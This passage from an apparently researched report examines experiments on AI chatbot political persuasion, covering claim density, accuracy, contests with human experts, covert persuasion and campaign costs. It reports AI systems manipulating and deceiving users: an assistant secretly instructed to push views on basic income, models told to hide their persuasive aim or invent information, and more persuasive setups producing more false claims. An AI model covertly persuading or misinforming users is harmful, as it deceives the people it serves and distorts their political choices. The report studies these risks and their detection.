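The evidence on votes is weaker because Lin and colleagues relied on what people said they would do. Two-thirds of the effect later disappeared, perhaps because participants forgot the arguments or because they had given some of their first answers out of politeness.

Petition signing is a better test because participants had to give their real details to a campaign group. Some may still have signed out of politeness, since they were in a paid study and a bot had just spent several minutes asking them to sign. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, but asking for a signature makes that aim fairly obvious.

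The eight-week field experiment avoids this problem because its chatbot argued covertly, so participants had no aim to guess. The chatbot moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Some of that gap might be due to participants in open conversations giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. But the covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up naturally, so many participants probably heard much less of the argument.

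### Perceived bias and warnings

Conversations with a model change beliefs less among people who distrust AI, but they still have an effect. Costello and colleagues combined three conspiracy experiments with 2,594 participants, who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale beforehand. Each additional point of trust was associated with an extra 2.1-point fall in belief, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Participants who were not persuaded often complained that the AI was biased or offered too little evidence.

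Trust was not randomly assigned in those experiments, so people with low trust may have resisted for other reasons. The 28% reduction in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is stronger evidence, because they randomly chose whom to warn that ChatGPT was biased.

Warning people that an AI intends to persuade them reduced a chatbot's effect on policy opinions in one experiment, but made no clear difference to conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*. The second result is too imprecise to conflict with the first. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 2.5, so a 28% reduction, about 3 points, is well within it.

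A campaign's opponents could tell voters that its chatbot is biased, and many voters would presumably assume so already. If this claim reduced the chatbot's effect by the same 28%, a 3.9-point shift would shrink to 2.8 points.

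## Why conversations persuade: many claims, less accuracy

Chatbots seem to persuade people largely by making many factual claims. In the largest experiments, the models and instructions that produced more claims usually changed opinions more, but a smaller share of their claims was accurate.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The *Levers* study tested several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which British adults talked to a model that argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

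Conversations moved opinion about 3 points more than single messages did. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used to train it. Across 17 models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. The increase was slightly larger, 1.8 points, among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

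Differences in post-training probably hide the effect of size among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size, moved it by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points expected from the overall trend for 100 times as much computation. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, concludes that post-training matters more than size.

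The researchers post-trained two open models to imitate persuasive conversations, which made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. Using a reward model to choose each reply added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. This method raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models.

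A small operator would struggle to copy this method, even though the Llama model itself is cheap to run. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured each person's change of opinion.

Using personal data made the conversations only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, the prompt included the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. In others, the researchers had trained the writing model or the reward model on this information and on details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more than one point.

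The instructions mattered more. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The simplest, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one that asked for plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, have worked for human campaigners, but both did worse than the simple prompt. They may still work better when a person uses them.

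### Counting claims

To see why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 claims from about 669,000 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the automated checker's at 0.87, close to the earlier figure of 0.84 for accuracy. The messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this check is weaker evidence about models that make many more claims. The automated checker could also be consistently too harsh or too lenient and still correlate highly with the fact-checkers.

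Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and among commercial models it explained 75%.

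Claim density explains the reward model's success less well. Using the reward model to choose the open models' replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as better arguments or tone.

### How accuracy fell

Overall, the automated checker rated 81% of claims accurate. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy differed when the researchers changed the model, its training or its instructions.

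| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt | +2.3, average of all models | −10 to −16, two most persuasive models |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3, no clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent information | −0.7, no clear change | −2.5 |

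Every change that clearly raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most effective model, training and instructions. Conversations using this combination moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

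A participant in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore have read roughly seven false claims instead of one, and roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five. They could learn more from such a conversation and also come to believe more false things.

The false claims may be a side effect of asking for more facts, since a model may invent evidence once it has used up the best-known evidence for a position. Across the study's conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

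A more direct test was to tell the Llama model to invent information, which did not make it more persuasive. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

### The contest with human experts

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, they should have an advantage over people, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with a model or a person, without being told which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all instructed to lead with information.

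The human persuaders included a random group of survey workers and the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

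| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models were more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Their advantage was largest among participants who began with low support for the position, who are usually the hardest for a campaign to persuade. No individual persuader was clearly better than the models. In the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

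The models produced far more text in a given time than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The researchers first tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

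Within the second experiment, the AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The equivalent lead over the same group before coaching was 6.0 points. (The table gives a smaller figure for debaters because it pools the models' results across experiments.)

The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a slowed-down AI whose replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. It made 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted version, and was 4.2 points less persuasive. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

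The chat platform made the human persuaders slower than they might be in a real campaign. It blocked copying and pasting, and it stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs, which would give them some of a chatbot's advantage. The contest also involved only text between strangers, so it doesn't show how the models would compare with a friend or a canvasser at the door.

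### Donations and lasting effects

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

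Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude, so larger gifts probably account for most of the difference.

This result doesn't show that making more claims increases donations. The researchers did not test a slowed version of Claude here, and participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about. The gap was largest for making a concrete plan to give. In the petition experiments described earlier, the information strategy increased signing the least. Evidence about what a donation will achieve may work differently from evidence that a policy is right.

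The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same positions 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

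Politeness towards the researchers may account for part of the original 12.9-point effect, but it does not easily explain the 1.9 points that remained. The effect of talking to a campaign's chatbot in January will probably have mostly faded by a November election, unless later messages renew it.

### Whether the claims do the persuading

Neither study randomly varied the number of claims by itself. The *Levers* study randomly assigned each participant a model and prompt. The contest randomly assigned participants to talk to a person, an unrestricted AI or a slowed one. These comparisons show cause and effect, but each changed more than the number of claims.

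The slowed AI, for example, also wrote fewer words and kept people waiting. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. This pattern fits an explanation based on information, though it doesn't rule out some effect from the delay.

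The rest of the evidence is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations in the contest, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the groups also differed in skill and preparation, and 13 data points are too few to separate these influences.

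The coached debaters don't fit this pattern well. Their number of claims rose by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made only 4.6 per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had some other advantage that made up for having fewer.

Extra claims probably also have diminishing returns. In the contest, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. That is just over half the rate in the *Levers* study, where most conversations had far fewer claims.

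In their first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, which cut the average number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the brief version reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the original, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The comparison is rough because conspiracy beliefs differ from policy opinions, but it suggests that a chatbot can make a third fewer claims and still be about as persuasive.

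Removing evidence altogether cut the effect in that experiment to about a third of its original size, but part of that loss could come from poorer writing rather than the missing facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* objects to this kind of test because a model that has to avoid facts may write worse in other ways.

The same paper provides the strongest evidence against the idea that more information is always more persuasive. It tested the information prompt from the *Levers* study on newer models. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and, as the previous section showed, reduced GPT-5's by even more. The prompt did make the models cite more sources and numbers, but it may have displaced tactics that worked better, such as GPT-5's frequent calls to action.

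Conversations with more sources and numbers did not produce larger changes of opinion in that paper either. This result is weaker evidence, because a model may offer more sources and numbers to someone who keeps disagreeing. The paper also rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims.

A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive even when the chatbot makes many claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, GPT-5.6 Terra used the information prompt and made about two claims per message, 2.9 times the average in the *Levers* study. It moved opinion by 12.6 points, but by only 6.3 points among people who had first read its aim and instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim.

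The model and its instructions were the same for both groups, and the informed participants wrote slightly more messages, so they probably did not receive fewer claims. They reported arguing back more in their minds. A large number of claims evidently persuades readers much less when they know why the chatbot is making those claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little to the case, or a longer list could be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

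An operator would benefit from knowing which explanation is right. If readers mainly need the one argument that suits them, a short message could work nearly as well as a long conversation, as long as the operator knows which argument to use. A single tailored message has reduced conspiracy beliefs, which is consistent with this explanation. If readers are mainly impressed by the number of claims, weak or irrelevant claims could work too.

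Long, fast replies may also leave people less time to question what they read. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, though both remaining effects were small and uncertain.

### Who can keep the claims accurate

Participants in the contest were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

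Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Some of that gap may come from mistakes by the automated checker, which make the count of accurate claims less precise.

An operator therefore can't rely on complaints or satisfaction scores to reveal that a chatbot is making false claims. Measuring changes of opinion won't reveal it either, because false claims can accompany large changes. If a developer trains a model only to change opinions, the training doesn't penalise false claims that readers accept. Accuracy has to come from the developer's training, the operator's instructions and whatever checks the operator pays for.

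A model can be persuasive without being inaccurate. In the contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. In the *Levers* study, training open models on persuasive conversations made them more accurate and no less persuasive. Larger open models were also more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same training.

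Commercial models did not follow that pattern. In one of the *Levers* experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. GPT-4.5's accuracy under the information prompt also varied between experiments, from 56% to 72%. Operators can't assume that the newest model will be the most accurate, and have to test it with the instructions and subjects they will use.

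Checking a campaign's claims costs much more than reading its replies for obvious problems. Suppose a campaign holds 10,000 conversations using the most persuasive combination from the *Levers* study. At 22.5 claims per conversation, it would make 225,000 claims, about 67,500 of them inaccurate. If a checker paid $25 an hour could check one claim a minute, checking all the claims would take 3,750 hours and cost about $94,000. By the earlier estimate, reading the replies would cost about $22,000.

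Many of those claims would be repeats, so the campaign could instead check a few hundred facts once and tell the model to use only those. This might make the conversations only slightly less persuasive, because inaccurate claims had no measurable effect beyond adding to the number of claims, and accurate ones could replace them. The campaign would still have to check a sample of conversations for claims the model had added.

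## Reaching people: from a sent message to a changed vote

A campaign that has paid to check its chatbot's claims still has to get voters to talk to it. When campaigns use advertisements or text messages to invite voters to chat, only one or two in a hundred do. When researchers let people use a persuasive assistant for whatever they liked, it had about a tenth of the effect on their opinions that one openly persuasive conversation had.

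### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to push a political view. They built an assistant with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants.

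Participants first used the assistant for about four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips, to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, of 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The assistant argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same assistant without the instruction.

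The researchers chose this policy to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally when people discuss jobs, money or automation. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The group of 632 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Afterwards, they all answered the questions again. The experiment could therefore compare hidden and open persuasion in the same population.

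| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, if it were on the ballot | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

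The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, though it is statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered test, which was only for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

### Few openings, and little effect when they came

The first reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

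Other subjects came up less often on the platform: economic problems in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company that wanted to influence views on abortion would have to wait a very long time for users to mention it, or raise it in conversations about something else, as Grok did with South Africa.

The second reason is that the argument had little effect on people who encountered it. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If encountering the argument had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, but it was only 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the argument was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect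 of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and it fell by another factor of five because the arguments people did see were less persuasive.

A passing remark exposes people to much less persuasion than a debate does. In a typical conversation where the hidden assistant raised basic income, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Many participants had also had time to forget. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the previous week. People chose when to have those conversations, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is consistent with other experiments that found effects fading over time.

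More exposure did not clearly increase the effect. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would provide. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. The average effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

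The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Hidden instructions can also work if the subject is certain to come up. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the end of the study, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

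### One-sided hedging and suspicious users

The assistant argued for basic income more readily than against it. It often made the case in favour directly, without mentioning drawbacks, but often acknowledged the policy's supposed benefits before expressing doubts when it argued against. Participants assigned to hear the case in favour averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear the case against.

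The hidden instruction moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy and supporters only 0.022 away from it. The open conversation moved supporters further than opponents (0.42 against 0.22), so supporters weren't simply harder to persuade. The comparison is exploratory and the estimates of the hidden effects are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with the earlier finding that models hedge arguments against a proposition more than arguments for it. More participants supported the policy than opposed it, so nearly two-thirds of the group received the weaker case, the one against the policy. If that case had worked as well as the case in favour, the average effect would still have been only about 0.06.

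The researchers had tried to prevent this imbalance. With their first draft of the instruction, the subject came up in 8 of 40 test conversations when the model argued in favour and 2 of 40 when it argued against. They used software to revise a shared template until the rates were 30% and 23%. But in the first week of real use, 29% of participants assigned to the favourable side and 16% of the others encountered the subject. An operator who writes mirror-image briefs for two audiences can't assume that the resulting messages will also mirror each other, and a short test may not reveal the difference.

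Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, these users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to think their assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 more likely to find it biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the experiment and trusted the platform about as much.

People's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 standard deviations in the open conversation, far more than in the hidden one. Hidden persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect on opinions and aroused about a twelfth of the suspicion. By this rough comparison, hiding the aim reduced suspicion by only a slightly larger proportion than it reduced influence.

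The effect in ordinary use could be smaller or larger than the experiment found. Payments and suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, and the researchers expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in well-known contests. But participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only about four weeks beforehand. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers did not post-train the models to be more persuasive. They cancelled a second follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

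A shift of 1 percentage point could still decide a close election, and a company that runs a popular chatbot could try to cause one by changing a few sentences. For a larger effect, the chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt easier to detect. Outside auditors could also send the chatbot the same questions regularly and look for changes in its answers. But almost no political campaign controls a popular chatbot, so most have to pay for people's attention.

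### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what that attention costs, in a paper that appeared in May 2025 and that a journal published in 2026. They combined the two steps of persuasion in one calculation:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

They estimated the effect from their experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, in which support rose by about 13 percentage points at first, but the gain had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had similar results, so they took 5 points as the lasting effect of either method under forced exposure.

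People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Practitioners told them that such advertisements had cost about $50 per thousand views late in the 2024 election, so persuading one voter would cost about $100.

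To find the cost of a chatbot conversation, the researchers recruited people in three ways. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. A second set of advertisements offered $1 for taking part and produced 102 conversations. They also recruited people through Prolific, a website where members take part in studies for money.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
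|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68, so free inference would lower the cost per persuaded voter by only $1.

The comparison depends heavily on the discount, which Chen and colleagues applied to the advertisement but not to the chatbot. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert estimated, it would persuade a voter for about $7, and the chatbots would cost seven to ten times as much. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. According to Google's data, these advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, or $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the harshest discount.

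The chatbot's 5-point effect may also be smaller outside a survey. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta. The Meta figures also count anyone who sent at least one message, whereas a typical participant in the original experiment sent four. Counting only the 73 people who sent two or more messages raises the cost of the $1 offer from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

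Newer chatbots may do better. In the August 2025 experiment described earlier, chatbots raised support for the same policy by about 50% more than a campaign video did. If that advantage lasted, it would reduce the chatbot figures to between $32 and $49, still several times the $7 for an advertisement with the median discount. Chen and colleagues present their work as a bounding exercise, and it is best read as showing that a chatbot could be cheaper than advertising if advertising works very badly. "Persuaded" here also means that someone changed their opinion on a policy, which is often easier to change than a vote.

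### Why the cheaper method is harder to enlarge

The cheapest method in the table can reach only a limited number of people. Prolific has about 110,000 active members in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost roughly $260,000 and persuade about 5,500 people, spread across the country. A state with 2% of the nation's adults might have 2,200 members, so a campaign there would gain 110 votes.

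Meta has a much larger audience, but few of its users want to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages. If that rate held, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, for about $4 million. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the advertisements came from a university, which people tend to trust more than other sponsors, and because the people keenest to chat would respond first.

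By comparison, Google estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people. On the harshest assumption, it would persuade 21,000 of them for about $2.1 million. That is 50 persuaded voters per 100,000 people reached, against 44 for the Meta chatbot. With the median expert's discount, the YouTube figure rises to 700. The advertisement has a tiny effect on nearly everyone who sees it, while the chatbot has a large effect on the few who accept the invitation. A campaign can also repeat the advertisement, but someone who has ignored one invitation to chat may well ignore the next.

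### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections mostly invited voters to chat by text message. A text reaches a voter directly, without a social network's software determining who sees it. CBS News reported in late October that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI texting. The number of campaigns doing so is hard to establish, partly because clients don't want publicity. Convos, one of the main vendors, told NPR in July that it had helped 10 campaigns the year before and was about halfway to its 2026 target of more than 100.

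These companies usually start with something short. Convos advises campaigns to introduce the bot and ask a question, because fewer people now read long political texts. Vector Political's figures, mentioned earlier, show how quickly the audience shrinks after that:

| Stage | Share | Out of 100,000 people texted |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the text | 5% to 10% | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Exchange ten or more texts | 10% to 20% of those who reply | 500 to 2,000 |

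The company's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one per hundred texts. Both sets of figures can be right, because one person may receive several texts and the company may not count a reply such as "stop" or "who is this?" as a conversation. But vendors choose how to count, so a campaign that hears "10% respond" should ask how many of those people discussed the candidate.

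Persuasion experiments are most informative about the last row of the table, because their participants typically exchanged several messages. If each long conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, texting 100,000 people would gain between 25 and 100 votes.

Reply rates could also fall as more campaigns adopt the method. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubted that AI was best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". One Ohio voter said she received up to five political texts a day. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, new phone features from companies such as Apple can also filter these messages out of the main inbox. Using a language model lowers the cost of answering voters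 who reply but doesn't help the first text get past these filters.

Disclosing that the sender is a virtual assistant may affect replies too. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients this in the first message. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that the disclosure puts some people off, while others reply more readily and talk for longer. He called the evidence anecdotal, and his company has a commercial interest in the answer.

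Some campaigns may find the conversations worthwhile even if they persuade nobody. Tom Carroll of Convos told Deseret News that his company reports which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. These reports can help a campaign choose its advertisements, although voters who reply to a text are unlikely to be representative of those who don't.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

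The best-documented example comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in spring 2026. Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the text offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "any time before you head to the polls". Joe Bachman, a co-founder of the group, said he got the idea after seeing that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote.

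Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people had received texts and over 10,000 had responded. A more detailed tally of unclear origin lists 1,172,587 voters texted, 21,316 conversations and a cost of about $84,000. That works out to about 7 cents per voter texted and $3.94 per conversation.

The counts of voters texted match, but the counts of conversations differ by a factor of about two. The 21,316 conversations could have come from 10,000 people, since voters could text the bot again at any time. But Deseret News gives the lower figure for conversations rather than people, so "more than 10,000" may be an early or heavily rounded count. If it is close to the true total, each conversation cost up to $8.40.

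On either count, the response resembles what other operators have seen:

| Invitation | Number reached | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, early 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Wisconsin, lower count | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin, higher count | 1,172,587 people | 21,316 | 1.8% |

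The cost per conversation is also close to the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid through Meta. Having a person approve every reply would add $2.20 per conversation, by the earlier estimate, and raise the Wisconsin figure by more than half.

Nobody has measured how many votes these conversations changed. Taylor won easily, so the result gives no clue. Any cost per vote therefore depends on an assumed effect:

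| Assumed effect of a conversation on the vote | Cost per vote at $3.94 a conversation | Cost per vote at $8.40 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points, as Chen and colleagues assumed | $79 | $168 |
| 2.1 points, the rise in Harris's share after talking to her bot | $188 | $400 |
| 0.7 points, if a third of that rise lasted | $563 | $1,200 |

The first row may be the best guide here, because many voters know little about judicial candidates and the campaign texted people it thought were undecided. The presidential figures come from a contest in which most people had already decided. But people who answer a political text are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to have firmer views. Some of them may already have supported Taylor.

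With an effect of 5 points, 21,316 conversations would produce about 1,070 votes, or 0.09% of everyone texted. The other 98% also received a message in support of Taylor, and many must have glanced at it. If the message raised her support in this group by 0.1 points, it gained about as many votes as all the conversations did, but if it annoyed people enough to lower her support by the same amount, it cancelled out those votes.

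This would be hard to settle even with a large experiment. Suppose the campaign had randomly chosen half of the 1,172,587 voters to receive texts, then used public voting records to compare turnout in the two halves. If turnout were about 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 0.09 percentage points before any statistical adjustment, as large as the effect the campaign was looking for. Measuring the effect on whom people voted for would be harder still, because the ballot is secret and the campaign would have to survey voters. An operator will usually have to guess how many votes its texts and conversations changed, even though it can count the messages and conversations exactly.

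### When voters start the conversation

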